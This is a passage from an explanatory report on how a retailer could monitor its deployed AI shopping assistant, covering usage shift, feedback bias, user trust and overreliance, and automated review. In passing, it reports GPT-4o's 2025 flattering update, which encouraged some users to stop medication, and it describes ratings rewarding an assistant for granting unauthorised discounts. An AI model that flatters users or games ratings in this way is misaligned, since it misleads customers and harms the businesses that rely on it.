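Live use: 0.45 × 95% + 0.30 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 84.75%

The assistant's accuracy on each type of question has not changed, but it now gives 15,250 wrong answers in 100,000 instead of 10,000. An engineer who saw only the overall figure might waste days looking for a fault in the model.

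The population stability index, which lenders use to check whether loan applicants have changed, condenses such a shift into one number. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the shares, then adds the results:

index = sum of (live share − tested share) × ln(live share ÷ tested share)

Orders contribute −0.15 × ln(0.75), or 0.043. Returns contribute nothing, and other questions contribute 0.15 × ln(2.5), or 0.137. The total is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one.

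Shifts of this size do happen. Chatterji and colleagues found that between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, and use of images and other media rose from 2% to about 7%. If the remaining topics are grouped sensibly, these rounded shares give an index of roughly 0.24. A falling share may not mean less use. Counts and colleagues saw the share of information requests fall in Microsoft's assistant during the summer of 2025, and noted that other uses might have grown faster.

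The index has several limits:

- It contains no information about accuracy. If the tested and live mixes swapped places, the index would still be 0.18, but accuracy would rise from 84.75% to 90%.
- It misses changes within a category. If "other" questions moved from gift cards to allergens, the index would be 0.
- It can't handle a category with a tested share of zero, because the formula would divide by zero. A completely new use therefore has to go under "other".
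- Small samples inflate it. With 20 categories and a live sample of 100 conversations, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.19, even if nothing had changed.
- A new version of the classifier can move the shares by itself, so the retailer should label both periods with the same version.

The retailer can use the index as a signal to look more closely, but the weighted average is more informative because it estimates the effect on customers. The estimate depends on accuracy within each category having stayed the same. That assumption is least safe for "other", where new kinds of questions accumulate, so the retailer should have people check a fresh sample from that category first.

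### Learning who the users are

The same answer can be adequate for a pharmacist and dangerous for a 12-year-old. To know whether people like these use the assistant, the retailer needs some information about its customers, but seldom their identities.

The large usage studies limit what analysts can see. Chatterji and colleagues worked with self-reported ages in bands of five to seven years. For occupations, an outside company matched public employment data to about 130,000 users in a data clean room, which lets two parties analyse combined data without seeing each other's records. It released results only for groups of at least 100 users, so 99 anaesthetists would be counted in a broader medical group or left out. Counts and colleagues grouped Microsoft's users by job title and reported only results based on at least five users from five customer organisations.

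Minimum group sizes do not remove every privacy risk. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium, which reveals that the one remaining user's frustration was high. How large a group must be also depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster to 20 identifiable people is much worse if they sought advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming.

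These methods also leave out some of the people who matter most. Chatterji and colleagues excluded everyone who gave an age under 18, so their study can't show how children use ChatGPT, and it would count a child who claimed to be 20 as an adult.

The retailer could instead have a classifier label the conversation, with labels such as "the writer says they are a health professional" or "the product is for a child", without adding anything to the customer's account. The wording matters, because "my daughter is 12" probably comes from a parent. Analysts would see only failure rates for groups above a minimum size, and could combine several weeks of data for small groups. The labels would still miss people who never mention their age or job. For questions about allergens or medicines, the retailer should therefore give every customer an answer that would be safe for a child to follow.

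## Reading complaints, ratings and behaviour

Once the retailer knows what its customers wanted, it can look for signs that they didn't get it. A few customers give explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate rating, report or complaint, but they are an unusual group. Many more give implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as rewording a question or asking for a human, from which an analyst infers a reaction. This inference is uncertain because the same behaviour can have several causes.

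Both kinds depend on the customer noticing a problem, so neither reveals an invisible failure such as the false answer about the coat.

### What each signal misses

| Signal | Who produces it | What it misses | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (explicit) | Customers with a strong opinion | People who are mildly content or in a hurry | Some people rate the returns policy, not the answer |
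| Report on a reply (explicit) | Customers who spot an error and know where to report it | Errors that customers believe | One determined person can send dozens |
| Support ticket (explicit) | Customers with an order or money at stake | Problems too small to be worth a call | The customer may blame the courier for a date that the assistant got wrong |
| Public complaint (explicit) | People with an audience or a striking screenshot | Dull failures, and failures that affect few people | A thousand reposts can come from one incident |
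| Rephrasing (implicit) | Customers who still hope for a better answer | Those who give up at once | The customer may be refining a request after a good answer |
| Correction (implicit) | Customers who know the right answer | Those who asked because they didn't know | The customer may be wrong |
| Abandonment (implicit) | Anyone who leaves early | People who stay and struggle | Satisfied customers leave too |
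| Undoing an edit (implicit) | Customers whose order or address the assistant changed | Conversations that only give information | The customer may have changed her mind |
| Switching to a human (implicit) | Customers who can wait or phone | Those who can't find the option | Some people ask for a human before reading any answer |

Corrections are the most specific of the implicit signals, but they come mainly from people who already know the subject. For detecting a false returns deadline, a support ticket is more useful, even though it arrives weeks later and may be about the shop's refusal to accept the return rather than the chat. The retailer could search its tickets for phrases such as "the chat said" or "I was told online".

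An apparently good sign can be just as ambiguous. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design*, some people admitted that when short of time they copied an answer without checking it, or accepted a poor one and fixed it themselves. Copying is therefore weak evidence that the answer was right. The retailer also partly controls how many customers switch to a human, since the number will fall if a designer makes that option harder to find.

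### When unhappy customers rate more often

Suppose 90,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations leave the customer satisfied and 10,000 do not. If 1% of satisfied customers and 5% of dissatisfied customers leave a rating, the retailer receives 900 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down. Only 64% of its ratings are positive, although 90% of its customers are satisfied.

This is response bias, a difference between the people who answer and those who don't. If *q* is the true share of satisfied customers and unhappy customers are *k* times as likely to rate, then:

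positive share of ratings = *q* ÷ (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

Collecting more ratings doesn't help. If twice as many people in each group rated, the retailer would have 1,800 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, which is still 64% positive.

Trends in ratings are unreliable too. If unhappy customers are five times as likely to rate as happy ones, a fall in true satisfaction from 90% to 85% would lower the positive share of ratings from 64% to 53%, which exaggerates the decline. The share would also fall to 53% if satisfaction stayed at 90% but a new page design made unhappy customers eight times as likely to rate.

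If the retailer knew *k*, it could correct the bias by multiplying the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down by *k*. Here *k* is 5, and 900 ÷ 500 × 5 gives nine satisfied customers for each dissatisfied one, or 90% satisfied. If the retailer assumed a *k* of 3, it would estimate 84%, and a *k* of 10 would give 95%. It can't tell from the ratings alone which value is right.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, used a simulation to measure how far selection bias can skew average ratings. They started with 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted 62.5% of them as satisfactory, and dropped about half because they didn't fit a clear topic group. They then generated artificial ratings, making unhappy users more likely to rate by an amount that varied by topic. When satisfied and unhappy users were equally likely to rate, the plain average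 of the ratings was 2.5 percentage points off. The error grew to 18 points when unhappy users were up to three times as likely to rate, and to 36 points when they were up to ten times as likely.

Their best correction reduced the 36-point error to about 8, with a wide margin of uncertainty (38% to 72%). They had to assume in advance that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that unhappy users are about 2.5 times as likely to. These assumptions fit most of the simulated cases. Where unhappy users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the correction was off by 12.5 points, much worse than the plain average. Morandi and Viswanathan write that any operator can read the necessary figures from its own feedback. That seems too optimistic, because the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up depends on how good the answers are as well as on who chooses to rate.

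A better source is a survey of randomly chosen customers, in which far more of those asked will answer. If 38% of satisfied customers and 50% of dissatisfied customers replied, the survey would show 87% satisfaction, close to the true 90%. The retailer could compare this figure with its ordinary ratings to estimate *k*, and repeat the survey whenever it changes the rating button. But even a perfect estimate of satisfaction would not reveal the failure involving the coat, because that customer was satisfied when she closed the chat.

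### How often people react in the conversation

People often comment on an answer in their next message without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They looked for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying it was wrong and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. More than half of the later messages in long conversations contained feedback, most of it negative.

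A retailer can't use that figure to predict how much feedback it will get. Of the 109 conversations, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were trying out and comparing chatbots, and an earlier study had already identified feedback in them. The other 34 were a random sample from WildChat, but people often write a fifth or sixth message because something is still missing.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much lower figure in a much larger sample. For *WildFeedback*, they used GPT-4o to search 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one user message. It found feedback in 12.8% of them, with 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones. The two results differ partly because the 12.8% is a share of conversations, while the figure from Liu and colleagues is a share of later messages. Liu and colleagues also used a broad definition, which counts "Could you label y-axis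 in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short.

Automatic detection probably also explains some of the gap. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their own labels, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o did better in the larger study, but its agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was still moderate (kappa 0.50). Before using a model to count reactions, the retailer should have people label a few hundred of its customers' messages and check how many reactions the model misses.

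### Detecting dissatisfaction that users report themselves

In both of those studies, outsiders decided whether a message showed dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used labels from the users themselves, who had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. It then tested whether a program could identify the messages that users wrote just after those replies. The English data had 824 user messages from 107 conversations, and 147 of those messages (17.8%) followed a dissatisfying reply.

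The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector scored each message on how likely its writer was to be dissatisfied, and the researchers sorted the messages by that score. They then moved a cut-off down the list and calculated precision and recall at each position, as if the detector had flagged every message above it. Plotting precision against recall gives the curve, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

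Suppose that two of ten messages express dissatisfaction and that a detector ranks them second and fifth. Precision is 1/2 when the cut-off is at the second message and 2/5 when it is at the fifth, so the average is 45%. A perfect ranking would score 100%. In a long list, a random order scores about the base rate, because every stretch of a shuffled list contains roughly the same share of dissatisfied messages. The base rate in this study was 17.8%, so a detector had to score above that to do better than a random order.

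The best detector was a small language model trained on part of the data. It read each message together with the user's previous one and scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1, which received only instructions and at most two examples, scored about 26%. So the messages contain some evidence of dissatisfaction, but these detectors would raise many false alarms or miss many unhappy users.

The user's reaction may also have contributed less than it seems. The same small model scored 32.0% when it read only the assistant's reply. Scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers divided the data. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have made the task easier. The study also leaves out people who were so dissatisfied that they left, because it labelled only follow-up messages.

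Individual cases suggest what to look for. One user asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more", and the repetition was a sign of dissatisfaction. Another wrote a full request in capital letters, got a long answer and replied only "SHORTER". Saito and colleagues found that some detectors improved greatly when they could compare a message with the previous one, because a sudden change in style or length stood out.

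This advantage did not appear in Polish or Japanese. In one Japanese conversation, the user corrected the assistant about a television programme but did not mark its reply as dissatisfying. The samples were small (20 Polish conversations and 26 Japanese), so the reason could be the amount of data rather than the language. Either way, a retailer with customers in several countries should test its detector separately in each language. It should use the scores to choose conversations for people to read, not report them as a rate of dissatisfaction.

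### Whether feedback leads to better answers

If users' reactions show what went wrong, a model that reads them should be able to write a better answer. Liu and colleagues tested this with conversations in which the user had reacted negatively. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the original request alone, and another after also reading the poor answer and the user's complaint. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, then compared the two.

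The reward model preferred the answers that used the complaint in only 48% of the LMSYS cases and 44% of the WildChat cases when its input included the complaint, and in 19% and 9% when it did not. The researchers also trained two small models on the new answers. Compared with training on answers written from scratch, training on answers that used the complaints raised scores on a set of short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on longer, harder questions in all four.

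Liu and colleagues concluded that such feedback is a noisy training signal, partly because people sometimes praise the wrong thing. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users thanked the model for answering a request it should have refused. A customer who talks the retailer's assistant into an unauthorised discount will probably give it a thumbs up too, so using the ratings as a training reward could teach the assistant to grant more of them.

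Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this conclusion. They collected 1,000 cases of negative feedback from public conversations, after using a model to filter out complaints that only reflected personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. About half of the complaints passed this filter. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each original answer, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A stronger model judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

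| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved the issue without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved the issue with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without the complaint | 55% | 52% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 33% | 35% |

The last two rows come from a separate test in which the same judge chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It called the remaining cases ties. In 215 of the large model's cases, only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue. The judge preferred the revision made without the complaint in 63% of those cases.

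The resolution rates are less reliable than they look. The judge checked each revision against the complaint, but only one of the two models was given the complaint when it wrote its revision, which gave it an advantage. Users can also complain about something that was correct. When a person checked 63 of the judge's verdicts, agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.24).

A second experiment provides firmer evidence because the errors were known. The researchers planted mistakes in 500 good answers, for example by swapping a cause with its effect, to produce 2,000 faulty ones. The human and the judge agreed well on which revisions had fixed the mistake (kappa of 0.81). Simulated feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%. When the judge compared an original answer with its faulty copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But when it compared two full revisions by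 the large model, only one of which had fixed the mistake, it chose the right one just 55% of the time. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have skewed the judge's choices.

### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, a model asked which answer was better tended to prefer the one written without the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against the feedback, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues took it as evidence against the model's judgement.

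Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as an improvement. A comparison of overall quality may favour a reply that is better organised and more pleasant to read but still gives the wrong returns deadline, whereas a check for that specific error will not. The teams also started from different material. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints about taste and started both versions from the faulty answer. Liu and colleagues kept all negative feedback and let the competing version start afresh, so it could avoid the original mistake without any information about it.

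However, a biased judge doesn't explain all of the results. The reward model in the earlier study showed no preference for the feedback-based answers even when it could read the complaint, although it was older and weaker than the judge in the later study. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models, so their work doesn't overturn the poor results on long questions. There is good evidence that a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to, but much weaker evidence that training on many complaints produces a better model.

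The first of these is the one that matters for monitoring. When the retailer repairs an answer, it should check whether the new version deals with the complaint and matches the returns policy, instead of asking a model which version is better. Shi and colleagues found something similar. GPT-4o was more likely to choose the answer written to meet the user's requests when they gave it a checklist of those requests. This is partly by design, since the same checklist had guided the writing of that answer.

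### Combining individual reports

A single report that the assistant gave the wrong deadline could be a one-off, but forty such reports in a week probably reflect a recurring problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal way to identify such patterns. People who use or are affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and acts on the combined evidence if it meets a stated condition.

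The administrator can be the system's developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity. A developer knows about recent updates and can reverse them, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outsider sees little beyond the reports and can't change the system, though it can apply legal or public pressure. The retailer, which uses the system, can change its own documents and instructions but has to persuade the model company to fix the model.

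Dai and colleagues compare two American reporting systems to show why combining reports matters. Analysts search the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Their work helped establish that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly among younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in its database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted.

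Social media sometimes combines users' complaints by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of extreme flattery, including replies that encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts helped by showing that many people had the same problem. The examples were also funny or shocking, so they spread easily. A wrong returns deadline isn't funny or shocking, and a fault that affects only a few customers may never attract attention this way.

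Combined reports are still subject to response bias. Suppose the retailer receives 40 reports of wrong deadlines, and 30 come from customers who write in Spanish, who account for only 10% of conversations. Per conversation, these customers report wrong deadlines 27 times as often as everyone else. They may be more willing to report, which would explain part of the difference. If the retailer is confident that they are at most three times as willing, then they must still be getting wrong deadlines at least about nine times as often. Dai and colleagues describe a method for finding unfair treatment that relies on a similar limit on how much reporting rates can differ.

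People other than the user can also report problems. Dai and colleagues include patients whose doctors use an AI note-taker and relatives of ChatGPT users among the possible reporters. The retailer's most useful reporters might be its shop staff. The employee who refuses to take the coat back hears the customer say that the chat promised 60 days, and is probably the first person in the company to learn of the error. With a button on the till marked "customer was given a different rule online", the employee could record it in seconds.

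The proposal is a position paper, so it does not show that such a system works for a general AI product. The weaknesses it lists include organised groups flooding the system with false reports, affected people never learning that they can report, and developers receiving the evidence but doing nothing. Outside administrators often depend on grants and may have to close when the grants run out.

### Keeping the effort low

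Customers have no obligation to give the retailer feedback, and each extra question makes them less likely to answer. Some don't know that they can give feedback. *Feedback by Design* reports interviews with 16 people, five of whom had little experience with AI on complex tasks. Four of those five had not realised that they could give feedback. The experienced users knew, but found it hard to put the problem into words or didn't think it worth the time to check an answer in detail.

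The team then built a chat interface that made feedback easier. Users could highlight a passage and attach a comment, undo a step, or tap a ready-made instruction such as "regenerate using only the highlighted changes". If they couldn't explain what was wrong, a side panel showed them short questions. Twenty people each did one writing task with this interface and one with ChatGPT, and they gave more feedback, and more useful feedback, with the new interface. However, they had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, and few shoppers would spend that long discussing a purchase.

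Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much a simulated user said about a planted mistake, and found that even very brief feedback helped. Feedback that explained how to fix the mistake raised the success rate by 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Naming the problem without the solution raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and just saying that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10.

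After a customer taps thumbs down, the retailer could therefore offer an optional second tap with three choices: "the information is wrong", "it didn't answer my question" and "I understand the answer but don't like the rule". The third would separate complaints about the returns policy from complaints about the assistant, which a plain rating mixes together. An optional text box could follow. The button sends the identifier of the rated reply, so customers don't need to describe what is already in the logs.

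Satisfaction surveys can use the same random 1% sample as the question about customers' goals. Someone who uses the chat once a month will see a survey about once every eight years. The retailer should ask some of these customers again after a few weeks, when they have received the parcel or tried to return the coat. One yes-or-no question is enough for this follow-up: "Did what the assistant told you turn out to be right?"

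## Measuring what users believe about the system

A follow-up survey shows whether an answer was right, but by then the customer has usually acted on what she believed when she closed the chat. To find errors like the one about the coat, the retailer therefore has to measure customers' beliefs and compare them with the facts.

### Satisfaction, trust and correctness

Satisfaction is how a customer feels about the exchange, trust is her attitude towards the assistant, and correctness is whether the answer matches the facts. The customer with the coat was satisfied and trusted the assistant, but had the wrong answer. Another customer might be annoyed by a correct refusal and still believe it. A third might doubt an answer but follow it because she has no time to phone the shop. An assistant that flatters its customers could increase their satisfaction and trust without giving more correct answers.

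Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also separate trust from reliance, which is observable behavior. They define overreliance as accepting a model's incorrect recommendations. Underreliance is rejecting correct ones. The confidence gap is the difference between how likely users think the model's answers are to be right and how often those answers are right.

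Suppose the retailer checks 1,000 answers and finds out which ones customers accepted, meaning they acted on the answer or intended to. The figures are invented.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

The dashboard shows 96.5% acceptance, but 90% of the answers are right. Customers accepted 85% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.2% of the right ones. If they learned to spot every error and treated right answers as before, acceptance would fall to 88%, and a manager who saw only that figure might think the assistant had got worse. If customers put the chance of a right answer at 96% on average, the confidence gap would be six percentage points.

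Most of these customers asked when they didn't know the answer, so an 85% acceptance rate for errors doesn't mean that 85% of them abandoned a correct belief. To measure how often people do that, a study has to record what they think before they see the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did so with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with a model's help. Physicians adopted the model's advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and resisted it in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Although the advice helped overall, physicians failed to adopt correct advice, and failed to resist wrong advice, in more than a third of the cases where each error was possible.

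The physicians were more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without, and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without. The answers with citations may also have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the retailer shouldn't assume that a link to the returns policy protects customers, because Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer.

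### What people think language models know

The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers often give some indication of which answers are wrong, but users don't see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches people through the text. In its experiments, each of 301 participants read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

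To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum of (group's share of answers × absolute difference between confidence and accuracy)

Suppose the retailer's customers are 95% sure of 600 answers and 70% sure of another 400, and that 90% of the answers in each group are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 percentage points. Average confidence is 85%, so comparing it with the 90% accuracy would suggest that customers are too cautious, even though they are overconfident about 600 of the 1,000 answers.

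Discrimination was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. It was 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities but only 59% to 60% for the participants' confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination improved. But participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. A warning from the retailer's assistant would similarly be more useful if it came with a quick way to reach a human agent.

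The size of the confidence gap may not apply to current assistants. The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Anyone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence also works only if answers given with more confidence are more likely to be right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used model that runs on people's own devices, found that its confidence scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that its confident errors looked the same as its confident correct answers. Asking a question several times and comparing the answers helped reveal errors, though it would miss those the model repeats consistently, such as the false answer about the coat.

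### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even experts can misjudge what an AI system has done for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers had worked on the same software projects for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools.

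The programmers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The uncertainty is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even the low end is a slowdown. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6). They were wrong about the effect of AI, which is harder to observe because nobody does the same task twice under identical conditions. Users of other systems have the same difficulty when they estimate how much time an assistant saved them.

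The slowdown itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The second experiment therefore can't establish how accurate programmers' beliefs are now, but the first is still a clear case of experienced users being wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

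### How skill affects what users notice

Skilled WildChat users were far more likely than unskilled ones to react to a failure, as described earlier. Potts and Sudhof also found that the most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. They attribute this partly to task difficulty, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale for the most skilled users and 1.5 for the least skilled.

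Multiplying these rates by the share of failures that were invisible in each group shows that invisible failures occurred in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and 21% of the least skilled users'. Visible failures occurred in about 38% and 3%, respectively. A company that judged its service by users' reactions would conclude that it served the least skilled users extremely well, even though they had more invisible failures.

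Skilled users also succeeded more often once Potts and Sudhof allowed for the task's difficulty and the conversation's length and subject. This doesn't prove that skill caused the success. Models assigned all the labels from the conversations, and users who ask good follow-up questions may succeed because they know more about the subject.

### Ways to measure belief

The retailer can add two questions to its survey of randomly chosen customers: "How sure are you that the answer is right?" and "What do you expect to happen if you return the item?" The second can reveal a misunderstanding even when the reply was correct. A reviewer has to check each reply against the policy to identify the wrong ones. With 200 responses a day and 10% of answers wrong, the retailer would find about 20 wrong answers a day. If customers accept 85% of those, the margin of error on that share would be about 16 percentage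 points after one day and about three points after 30 days. The questions may prompt customers to check the answer, so the retailer shouldn't use the surveyed group to estimate how many returns its shops refuse.

Surveys work less well for effects that people can't observe. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI in their work, the median respondent said it made them three times as fast. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed gains to overstate gains in value, because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR removed 3% of responses for serious inconsistencies, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest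 gains in value of any group.

Asking users about an event after the outcome is known, such as whether the shop accepted the return, avoids some of this guesswork. But it will miss errors that stop people from acting. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a coat, she may keep it and never learn that she could have got her money back. The retailer can find these cases only by checking the assistant's replies against the return policy.

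Researchers can also plant errors and see who catches them. To study overreliance, Liu and colleagues gave 77 people three tasks (a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan) with a chatbot that supplied some plausible false information. They recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, then checked how much of the false information ended up in the final work. People who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the instructions, copy whole passages and keep returning to its replies. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but accepted the false information anyway, so a follow-up question is poor evidence that a user has verified an answer.

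The set-up probably encouraged overreliance, because participants had to use the chatbot and the time limits made its help necessary. A retailer can't give real customers false refund rules to see whether they notice, so it would have to run such a test on paid volunteers who agreed to it, and correct the errors afterward.

Override and verification rates can be measured from ordinary use. Users override the system when they reject or change its output, and verify the output when they check it against another source, for example by opening the returns policy. In the invented table, the override rate is 3.5%, but 20 of the 35 overrides rejected a right answer, so the rate is informative only when the retailer knows which answers were wrong. People who override often can still misjudge the system. The programmers in METR's first trial accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions and still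 overestimated its benefit. Opening the policy page is weak evidence of verification, because a customer may not read it.

Field studies observe people doing their real work or shopping, preferably with random assignment. The retailer could send a random half of its refund questions to human staff, then compare what the two groups of customers believe and how many of their returns the shops refuse. Such studies are slow. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. METR's second trial shows that people may also refuse to go without AI.

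One solution is to compare two AI systems, so that nobody works without one. *METR's Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result the others reached in eight. Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back the tasks they most want AI for, but the result covers only one kind of work and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

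### When users perceive a decline that did not happen

Users can also believe that a system has got worse when it hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, declare a tie or reject both as bad. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout.

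For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when people cast most of the votes. We would expect this if people's standards rose, because people reject both answers when even the better one isn't good enough for them. A higher standard leads to more rejections without necessarily changing which answer they prefer.

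The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions could also have made votes harsher, but the increase remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the questions' language, content and difficulty. They couldn't completely rule out harder questions as a cause because the data didn't include the text of the questions. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

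Users who complain that a system has become worse are sometimes right. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found differences between the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's faults in 2025 at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. The retailer therefore needs a test that shows whether the assistant has become worse or users are judging it more strictly.

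Suppose a retailer's reviewers approved 80% of a sample of replies in March but only 72% in November. The retailer could mix 500 of the March replies with 500 from November, hide the dates, and give reviewers the policy that applied to each reply. If they now approve 73% of the March replies, their stricter standard accounts for seven points of the eight-point drop. The remaining point is well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues used a similar correction on Chatbot Arena. After they subtracted the monthly changes in other unchanged models, the average rise in rejections fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

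November's customers may have asked harder questions, so the retailer should also give the current assistant the March questions and the March documents. Reviewers could then compare the old and new replies without knowing which is which. Some replies will differ by chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on about 25,000 test questions. In the second run, 163 right answers became wrong and 168 wrong ones became right. With a compressed version of the model, the figures were 1,816 and 1,378.

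The difference between the numbers of the two kinds of change is better evidence of a decline than their total. One simple test divides this difference by the square root of the total. Ignoring the sign, the result is about 0.3 for the repeated run and 7.8 for the compressed model. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2. The retailer should include questions from customers who complained, since a fault that affects one language or one group of servers may not show up in a general sample.

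## Reviewing conversations and agent runs automatically

With 100,000 conversations a day, the retailer has to leave most of the reviewing to software. If the assistant becomes an agent that can cancel orders and issue refunds, reviewers also have to examine whole runs. A run is everything an agent does for one task, including its calls to tools such as the payment system.

The retailer can review conversations in four layers. Fixed rules search every conversation for known signs of trouble. Record checks compare the assistant's statements with tool results or databases. An LLM judge assesses qualities that are hard to express as a rule, and people read a random sample. The costs in the table are invented, and assume that a judge costs one cent per conversation and that a person needs three minutes to review one.

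| Layer | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Empty replies, error codes in a message, unfinished tool calls | Any pattern that nobody has written a rule for | Almost nothing, even for every conversation |
| Checks against records | A promised refund that the payment system doesn't show, a deadline that contradicts the current policy | Facts for which the retailer has no correct record | A few days of an engineer's time per check, then almost nothing |
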